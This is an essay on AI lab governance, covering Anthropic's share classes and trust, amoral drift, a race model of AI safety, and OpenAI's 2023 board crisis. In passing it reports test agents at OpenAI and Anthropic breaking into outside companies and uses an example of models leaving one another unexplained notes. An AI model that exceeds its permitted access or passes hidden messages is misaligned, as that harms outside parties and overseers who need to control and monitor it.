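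Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied the last of these to AI companies in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). He argued that internal auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also gave reasons why they might not help much: audit slows a company down, senior managers can capture it, and auditors have to be able to recognise bad practices. That last problem seems especially serious in AI, where there is no agreement on what good practice is.

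In the earlier example of a lab whose models leave one another unexplained notes a week before launch, the cultural view relies on engineers knowing that their colleagues would want to hear about it. Under a structural design, the release rules would forbid launching a model with unexplained behaviour unless an exception was granted, and only the head of safety could grant one. The head of safety would report to the board and have a budget and salary that didn't depend on the launch. An internal auditor would later sample the test logs to see whether similar behaviour had gone unreported.

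An engineer still has to notice the notes and record them, but doesn't need to be brave to do so, because filling in the exception form is part of the job. If staff fill in the form often enough and nobody punishes them for it, they may come to see reporting as normal, which is how Hopkins expects structure to produce a culture.

Budgets at an AI lab include computing power as well as money. A safety team that has to ask a product-minded executive for processors is in much the same position as a safety engineer at Texas City. Leike's complaint about computing power at OpenAI could therefore be about structure, even though he described the problem as cultural. The obvious remedy would be a guaranteed allocation that only the board could reduce.

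Bonuses are harder to fix because much of the pay at AI labs comes as shares, which reward staff for growth whatever their role. A lab could pay its safety staff and auditors mostly in cash, but it would then struggle to hire people who could earn far more elsewhere. Proponents of this view also recommend that at least some directors have no financial stake in the lab. Anthropic tried to achieve a similar effect by giving people with no financial stake the power to choose directors.

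### How Anthropic's shares divide control

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At the offer price, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google receive Class N shares, which generally have no vote. The other three classes carry votes but no right to the company's profits.

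The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. It doesn't vote on anything else that normally goes to stockholders. Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors.

Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders, holds the only Class F share. This share always has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, however many new shares Anthropic issues. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it, so four are enough, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. If the founders can't agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). With seven voters, a tie could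 happen only if someone abstained or left.

Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. According to thezvi, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.

| Decision | Who makes it | Smallest number of people needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electing or removing four of the seven directors | The trust | Three trustees, if there are five and a simple majority is enough |
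| Electing the other three directors | Founder LLC, through its 50.1% of votes | Four founders |
| Choosing new trustees | The existing trustees | Not public |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | Four directors, if all seven seats are filled |
| Overruling the trust | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading | Not clear |

Three trustees could therefore replace four directors, and the four new directors could outvote the others and dismiss the chief executive. On paper, this is a lot of power for three people with no financial interest in the company. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, so the real threshold could be higher.

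The trust's majority is also only one seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, described the board in early October, before the listing. One of the trust's four seats was vacant, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The charter at that time let the chief executive break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split along those lines. The trust's formal majority gave it little power until it filled the seat. thezvi also describes one of the trust's seats under the new charter as "trickier" than the others, and any limit on the trust's control of that seat could end its majority.

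### What the founders' share changed

The Legal 500 compared Anthropic's successive drafts and found that the founders' share was added after the first one, which left control with the trust. Before the filing became public in October 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to protect its founders from outside shareholders.

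Most of the power the founders gained would otherwise have gone to investors. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, and now the founders' votes can decide that seat too. Public stockholders can't win an ordinary vote against the founders even if they all vote together. The trust kept its four seats. The new arrangement looks stronger than the old one as protection against investors who want faster releases, but it is a weaker check on the founders because stockholders can no longer outvote them.

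Whether this is good for safety depends on what the founders want. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so they have less to gain from a high share price than their holdings suggest. Even so, Dario Amodei's 245 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and the fifth he has not pledged was worth about $4 billion.

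The founders' share has no expiry date, but it lapses once most of the co-founders have left. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with each director serving a three-year term. Companies have often used staggered terms like these to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board at one meeting. Ordinary stockholders would presumably decide the three seats that the founders' votes decide now, and the trust would keep its majority.

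This succession rule is perhaps the best argument for having a formal structure. Culture may work well while the founders run the company, but they will eventually leave, and their successors may want different things. The trust gives people who worry about AI risk today a way to limit what later managers can do.

Other parts of the arrangement fit the structural prescription less well. Anthropic describes its trustees, but not its directors, as financially disinterested. Because the trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. A rule meant for companies with a controlling owner therefore lets an executive help choose the people who oversee executives, although the trust can still elect whomever it likes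 to its own seats.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. As of October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both of them, so safety staff have a route to directors who don't owe their seats to management. But Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires a risky release to go to the board, so the committee may depend on managers to bring it the hard cases.

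### Who can overrule the trust

If the founders and employees can overrule the trust by voting together, as thezvi reads the filing, the trust may be powerless when it matters most. For example, if the trustees wanted to remove directors over a dangerous release that the founders and most of the staff supported, the people the trust is supposed to check could vote to overrule it.

On the cover of its October filing, Anthropic states that Class E shares vote on "certain limited matters" but doesn't list them, which fits this reading without settling it. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in the pre-listing charter, which required the trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock. The override was therefore probably in the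 unpublished trust agreement, and outsiders couldn't check how large a majority it needed.

There is a reasonable case for an override. Without one, five people who choose their own successors would permanently control a majority of the board, and nobody could correct them if they made a serious mistake or if someone captured the trust. Requiring both founders and employees to agree makes the override harder to use than if either group could act alone. Tying employees' votes to shares they have pledged to charity gives more say to those who have given up more of their financial interest.

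However, employees who pledge shares are colleagues of the founders, and many joined because they trusted the founders. If the trustees and founders fell out, the result could depend on whom the staff believed, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. Even with this carefully drafted structure, the outcome of the most serious dispute may therefore depend on the company's culture. thezvi reports that the Class E shares expire with the founders' share, so the trust may be harder to overrule once the founders have gone.

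### Whether the trustees know enough about AI

In its filing, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in its trustees, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees don't seem to be mainly AI safety specialists. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, comes from global health, and Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. thezvi calls the trust a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body.

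One reply is that trustees choose directors and don't evaluate models. Someone who has run a central bank or a large charity may be good at judging whether a director will stand up to a chief executive. Bernanke also has experience of a financial system in which many firms underestimated the same risk.

This is a fair description of the job, but trustees have to know when to use their powers. If Anthropic's managers say that an odd test result is harmless, a trustee without technical knowledge has to rely on someone else's opinion, and the people best placed to give one mostly work at Anthropic. The evidence from banks also favours expertise, since Ellul and Yerramilli's index gave credit for directors' banking experience and not simply for their independence. The trust could reduce the problem by hiring its own technical advisers or electing an AI safety researcher to the board. Neither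 Narasimhan nor Liddell is one, although Narasimhan runs a business in which regulators can reject a product after years of investment.

### An untested mechanism

Anthropic told investors that its structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The trust has elected directors, but as far as is publicly known, it has never removed one or forced management to change a decision. Nobody can say whether three trustees would replace four directors while customers, staff and stockholders were demanding a release.

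Defenders can answer that the trust's power may work without anyone using it, because Anthropic's managers may never propose a reckless launch if they expect the trust to object. This is possible, but outsiders couldn't tell such a trust apart from one that has no effect. A disagreement that the trustees won would be much better evidence that the power works.

Similar structures have existed for a long time. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares Anthropic's share classes with those of the New York Times. The controlling family's trust elects most of the newspaper's directors, partly to protect its editorial independence. The comparison is only partial, because the family also owns a valuable stake in the company.

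Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company controlled by a foundation with charitable purposes, is a closer test. In October 2025 the chair and six other directors announced they would leave, after failing to agree with the foundation on how far to change the board. So a foundation can replace most of the board at one of Europe's largest companies. But it acted because it thought the board had responded too slowly to changes in the market for weight-loss drugs. It wanted the company to compete harder, whereas Anthropic's trustees might one day have to make their company give up revenue.

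## The view that competition and capital override both

Novo Nordisk's foundation used its control to make the company compete harder. A third group of observers expects whoever controls an AI lab to eventually do much the same, whatever they originally intended. On this view, careful founders and well-drafted charters can hold off commercial pressure for a while, but someone has to keep resisting it because it is constant. Some of this pressure comes from people who can change a lab's course and would gain from doing so. The rest comes from rivals, who could push a lab into cutting corners even if it had no investors.

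### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Hart and Zingales described how a company can drift towards profit even when most of its shareholders would rather it behaved well. In their example, a company can earn $100 without polluting, or earn $150 and cause $60 of pollution damage to other people. Polluting is worse overall because it leaves society with $90 after the damage, instead of $100. A shareholder who counts each dollar of harm to others as more than about 83 cents of her own would vote against polluting.

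Suppose most shareholders care that much, the figures are in millions, and the company has a million shares, each worth $100 while it stays clean. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 a share to anyone who will sell, and announces that if he gets a majority, he will force out the remaining shareholders at $110.

A shareholder with a few hundred shares knows that her choice almost certainly won't decide the outcome. If the bid fails, she has sold at $120 and can buy her shares back at $100. If it succeeds, she gets $120 a share instead of $110. She does better by selling in both cases, and so does every other shareholder, so the bidder pays $120 million for a company that will earn $150 million and keeps the difference. Shareholders who would have voted against pollution have sold the company to a polluter, and a board that expects this may decide to pollute before a bid is made.

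Nobody has a matching incentive to clean up the dirty company. A buyer would have to pay at least $150 million for it, and once clean it would earn only $100 million. Hart and Zingales therefore expected companies to drift from clean to dirty, which they called amoral drift.

Hart and Zingales also said that this kind of takeover has largely ended in the United States. Courts have made it hard to force out remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and common takeover defences require a bidder to win a vote. They thought some drift might continue because many boards wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise the share price. Neither takeovers nor this mistaken belief looks like much of a threat to Anthropic, where the founders control most ordinary votes and the law requires directors to consider more than shareholders' returns. If labs like this drift, the cause is probably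 something else.

### Staff and suppliers who can leave

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, applied the idea to OpenAI in December 2023, just after Altman's dismissal and return. He wrote that no corporate planner had yet found a foolproof protection against amoral drift, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

Matteo Gatti's Jotwell review of Tallarita's article sets out two of Tallarita's reasons. The first is that investors can get around a company's governance by hiring its people. Microsoft had no formal say over OpenAI's nonprofit board, but it could offer jobs to Altman and his colleagues, which Tallarita compared to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. The second is that investors put their money where they expect a return. A lab that firmly ruled out putting profit first would raise less money than one that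 left the question open, and would have less to spend on computing power.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, extends the argument to employees. People on a fixed salary usually prefer a stable employer to a risky one, because they can lose their jobs if a gamble fails but gain little if it succeeds. Owning shares changes this by giving them a portion of the gains. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

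The chapter calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits "superstakeholders". They have more leverage than ordinary shareholders because the company can't operate without them. A shareholder who dislikes a decision can usually only sell, while researchers can leave together and a cloud provider can cut off computing power. By this argument, OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong group, because they limited outside shareholders' power and then gave shares to employees and suppliers who could do them much more damage.

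The chapter calls its account of OpenAI's crisis speculation. Staff who demanded Altman's return may have been protecting their shares, but they may also have trusted him or distrusted the board. Some employees say they would give up the money. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. A post like that doesn't commit him to giving up anything, though some employees have pledged shares to charity.

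A lab could give employees shares only if it meets safety targets, but someone would have to measure safety, and a danger might appear years after the usual three-year period ends. It could also raise cash for salaries by selling bonds that turn into shares if the company abandons its mission, which would penalize existing shareholders by diluting their stakes. But according to the chapter, too few investors would probably buy them.

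### A race between labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry alone could affect safety when *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability equal to that team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

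A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *μ*, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, a team gains little by skipping precautions.

If two teams don't know how capable either of them is and both choose the same safety level *s*, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se* more than losing, so this raises the team's expected payoff by *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. Neither team has a reason to change its safety level when the gain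 equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(2*e*). If *μ* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The result changes if teams know more about each other. When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level *s* depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. This isn't worthwhile if *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), the value it gets from losing. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake it, so it takes few precautions if its lead is small.

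Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or 0 if *μ* ≥ *en* |
| Only their own | 1 − *nμ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if *μ* < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] |
| Everyone's | 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if *μ* < *e*; otherwise the same plus (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] |

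Putting numbers into these formulas shows how much the answer depends on the inputs.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in these cases, and, more surprisingly, so does knowledge. AI labs know a fair amount about one another, and this seems to spur them on. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI set its newest model to work on a famous mathematical problem after researchers saw rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. This example shows information intensifying a race, but it doesn't show anyone cutting precautions.

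Several assumptions produce the high numbers. In the model, whoever finishes first wins the whole prize, whereas several labs have held the lead at different times and still sell their products side by side. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but some safety work makes an AI system more reliable and therefore more useful. Teams choose only once, so they can't reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one. Only the winning team's finished AI can cause a disaster, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing.

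The model is better at showing which conditions make a race dangerous than at estimating how dangerous the present one is. With some inputs, it predicts no danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, merging teams and jointly agreeing to take more care, any of which could change the outcome.

Anthropic's plans fit the model in one respect. thezvi reads its prospectus as ruling out unilateral steps to slow down, other than letting outside evaluators work inside the company. On his reading, Anthropic also says it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. A lab that believes this has a strong reason to hurry, even if its leaders fear what they are building. Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI safety, told the Hindustan Times that lab heads were well-meaning people "trapped in this race to the bottom".

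Hart and Zingales give a reason to doubt that competition always drives out good behaviour. Suppose a company can make 10 million units at $6 each using a dirty method or $9 each using a clean one. At a price of $12, staying clean costs it $30 million in profit. If competition pushes the price down to $8, the clean method loses money and the company would have to close to avoid the dirty one, but closing gives up only $20 million in profit. Principled shareholders then have less to lose and may be more willing to refuse the dirty method. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that in practice staff and managers would fight hard to keep the company open.

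They also considered two companies competing on price, one of which has already chosen the dirty method. If the other stays clean, it may lose the whole market to its rival, which could then do more harm than the two would have done together. This raises the question of whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would otherwise do. Any lab that builds dangerous systems because less careful people would build them anyway has to answer it.

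### Drift that nobody chooses

A team in the race model decides how much safety to give up, but the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that organisations can move towards an accident without anyone deciding to take more risk.

He pictured work inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, the workload becomes more than people will accept if it crosses the second, and the work becomes unsafe if it crosses the third. Managers try to save money, which moves work away from the first boundary, and staff try to save effort, which moves it away from the second. Both move it towards the third. People are always trying small variations in how they do their jobs, and they tend to keep the ones that save time or money.

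People notice quickly when they are over budget or exhausted, but they may not learn where the safety boundary is until they cross it. Extra layers of protection can make that boundary even harder to see, because one layer can fail without any visible effect if the others hold. One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Different people had decided on scheduling, loading and crew duties, and each could see only part of the danger their combined decisions created.

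This kind of drift can happen without anyone noticing a departure from the standard, unlike the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. At an AI lab, one team might shorten a test that recent models have always passed, while another might give test systems wider network access to save time.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its test agents had attacked outside companies. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had accidentally connected the test systems to the internet. Drift could have caused this mistake, but so could a single careless configuration. Determining which would require a record of how the two companies set up earlier tests.

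Rasmussen thought safety could hold under commercial pressure. He recommended showing people how close they were to the safety boundary and teaching them to work near it. For a lab, this might mean tracking how much testing time each model gets and reporting the figure to directors before it falls far.

### What happens to integrity in listed companies

If capital wears down a company's principles, listed companies should have weaker ones than similar private companies. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), in *The value of corporate culture*, tested something close to this. (Zingales is also one of the economists behind amoral drift.)

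Guiso and colleagues started with what companies claim about themselves. In their 2013 working paper, they reported that 85% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 had a section about their values on their websites, and that 70% advertised integrity or something similar. These claims had no detectable relationship with profitability, stock market valuation or the frequency of class action lawsuits. The one exception was that customers were more satisfied with companies that advertised integrity.

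The economists then used the Great Place to Work Institute's surveys from 2007 to 2011, answered by about 410,000 full-time employees at 679 companies. Employees rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that "management's actions match its words" and that managers were honest and ethical. Happy employees may rate everything highly, so the economists adjusted for answers to statements that had little to do with integrity, such as "I can be myself around here".

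Companies whose managers scored higher for integrity also had higher values of Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. A one-standard-deviation increase in integrity was associated with an increase of 0.19 or 0.47 standard deviations in Tobin's q, depending on the adjustment used. The link between integrity and profitability was weaker.

The 385 listed companies scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than comparable private ones. The gap isn't large, since the average listed company would still score higher than about 42% of private companies if scores follow a bell curve. The economists suggested that investors undervalue integrity because its costs are immediate and its benefits come later, so a chief executive who watches the share price will invest too little in it. Another possible reason is that a listed company's chief executive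 has to address staff and shareholders at the same time, and a message that reassures one group may trouble the other.

The study can't establish that going public caused the gap, since companies that choose to go public may have been different beforehand. Only two companies had survey results from before and after going public, and integrity fell sharply at one and rose slightly at the other. Every company in the sample had applied for a list of the best places to work, so the worst employers are probably missing.

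The findings are mixed for Anthropic. Listed companies that had once taken venture capital, as Anthropic did, scored higher on integrity than other listed companies. But having a founder on the board made no difference, which is some reason to doubt that Anthropic's founders will protect its culture. A high integrity score also doesn't imply safety, because managers who promised staff faster releases and delivered them would score well on the first statement.

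### Anthropic's growth and listing

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, according to thezvi. It started as a small group of researchers, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Schein thought that a group learns its assumptions through shared experience. If so, growth alone could make the culture harder to keep, because thousands of recent recruits missed the experiences that formed it.

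Some of Anthropic's former allies have turned against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September. But Anthropic has been open about pursuing self-improving AI, so the protest is better evidence of a dispute over strategy than of a hidden decline in standards.

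Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had always tried to show that a lab can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and to make safety something labs compete on. "We remain true to our vision", the spokesperson said. The statement describes Anthropic's aims but doesn't establish whether its culture has changed. The five anonymous sources are also limited evidence on that question.

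The prospectus shows how hard it is to address investors and staff at once. Nolan reported that the company warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". thezvi thought the company mentioned these dangers too briefly, and played down both the dangers and its willingness to pay for safety. A company selling shares has good reason to sound normal, but its staff may read the prospectus as a guide to what now matters.

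Anthropic could probably afford to delay a model, since by the end of June it had raised $141 billion and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its computing bills are a bigger constraint, because it can't cancel most of its cloud contracts, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that thezvi quotes.

It is too soon to know how being a listed company will affect Anthropic. Nolan's article appeared nine days after trading began, so any changes her sources had noticed came mostly from growth and from preparing to list.

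### Whether labs can govern themselves

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, and both left after his return. In a May 2024 essay for The Economist, they wrote that they had once hoped OpenAI's structure would let it govern itself, but based on their experience, they now believed that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. They called for governments to regulate AI, but warned that badly designed rules could protect the leading companies from competition.

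Their view carries unusual weight because they had tried to use the structure they were describing. But it is one case, and a board with better preparation or more staff support might have won. They were also on the losing side, and may find it easier to blame the incentives than their own decisions.

Some lawyers worry about the opposite outcome. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that OpenAI and Anthropic take billions from investors who want profits, then let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to give up. The title refers to the ice-cream maker whose independent board fought its owner, Unilever, over political causes. Governance Intelligence contrasts their argument with the more familiar worry about commercial drift. If they are right, the labs' leaders have more freedom than the drift argument allows, though they may not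 use it to sacrifice profit. Investors don't always push for profit either. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, noted that some shareholders were pressing companies to take social and environmental action that might reduce their market value.

A more direct reply is that companies under similar pressure behave differently. The banks that Ellul and Yerramilli studied went through the same financial crisis with very different results. Among AI labs, Meta has released the weights of some models for anyone to download, while Anthropic has kept its weights private. Those choices may reflect business models more than principles, but they suggest competition leaves labs some room to choose.

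The view that competition will eventually override safety is hard to test, because a lab that is still holding out may not have given in yet. Its supporters could make it easier to test by naming a decision and a period, for example by predicting that no lab will delay its best model for six months while a rival sells something similar.

Another reply is that safety can be profitable. Tallarita thought making it so was the best hope for private governance, and Anthropic's strategy depends on something similar. Businesses will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data or delete their files. They have much less reason to pay for precautions against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, and those are the precautions a lab under pressure is most likely to cut.

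Tallarita, like Toner and McCauley, concluded that governments have to step in, and he suggested controls like those on nuclear proliferation. But the competition that may weaken a lab's commitments can also discourage governments from regulating. According to the Hindustan Times, the Trump administration has regulated AI lightly because it wants to stay ahead of China.

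## When a board and its staff disagreed: OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

Toner and McCauley reached their conclusion about self-governance after five days in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. This is the best-documented case at any AI lab of formal power and staff opinion diverging, because the board had clear legal power to dismiss Altman and nearly all the staff opposed the dismissal.

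Much of the detail comes from the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Musk owns a competitor, and his lawyers called witnesses who would help him, but the witnesses testified under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could question them. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The jury did not decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

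### What the board could do

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit's board "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". No investor could vote on the board's members, not even Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion.

The directors' duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most work) benefits humanity. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, testified that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors may fire a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI's next board hired to review the events, likewise found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion.

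The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three were independent directors who held no shares in OpenAI: Toner, McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. A majority against Altman needed four votes, which meant Sutskever and all three independent directors.

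That majority had existed for only a few months. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, and OpenAI hadn't replaced them. In an October 2025 deposition, partially available as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. So the board had the formal power to remove the chief executive throughout, but the directors could use it only because some seats happened to be empty.

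### Why the directors acted

The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and that this made it harder for directors to do their job. According to Fortune (2026), Toner later testified that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, not any single thing.

She said, for example, that directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Shivon Zilis, then a board member, also said that directors had been extremely concerned about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis isn't a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but Toner has no such tie. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could resist investors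 only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. If they were right, the structure had already been failing for a year before the crisis.

The main written evidence was a 52-page memo that Sutskever prepared at the independent directors' request. It accused Altman of lying consistently and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever recommended dismissing Altman. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to end them. He used a disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak.

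Accounts conflict on whether safety was a reason. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of WilmerHale's review traced the decision to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or finances as causes. But Sutskever's memo also described an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review, and that she believed this was untrue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

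These accounts may be compatible. A false statement about a safety review is a reason to distrust whoever made it, even if the model was safe, so the directors could have acted out of distrust and still had safety in mind. But they had little evidence about the episode. Sutskever's memo covered what seems to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo. In his deposition he said he had heard about it from Murati, had not asked the lawyer concerned, and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. OpenAI never published WilmerHale's full report, so outsiders can't see how the firm assessed it.

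This conflict affects what the case can show. If WilmerHale was right, the events of November 2023 tested whether a board can control a lab at all, a more basic question than whether it can stop a dangerous model.

### Five days in November

The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November and made Murati interim chief executive. It expected Brockman to give up the chair and stay on as president, but he resigned that day. Three others, including OpenAI's director of research, also resigned that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

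OpenAI's executives met the board and said that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, and said she had put it more bluntly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but that this wasn't such a case.

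By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had this done because OpenAI's employees were already planning to leave together. He also said he couldn't get a straight answer from the board about its reasons, and called the affair "amateur city" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

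That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He didn't know which side had approached the other. The talks were very brief and ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The board had announced an interim chief executive and a search for a permanent one only a day or two earlier, so its plan must already have been in trouble.

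On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for every employee. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* puts the total at over 750, possibly because people were still signing. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, signed too.

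Many employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that OpenAI had been arranging before the board dismissed Altman. The dismissal put the deal in doubt, and it went ahead only after he returned, valuing the company at $80 billion.

Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Murati had also pressed the directors for a fuller justification. They had Sutskever's memo but never made its contents public. Doing so might have exposed Murati, who had supplied most or all of its screenshots and was by then running the company.

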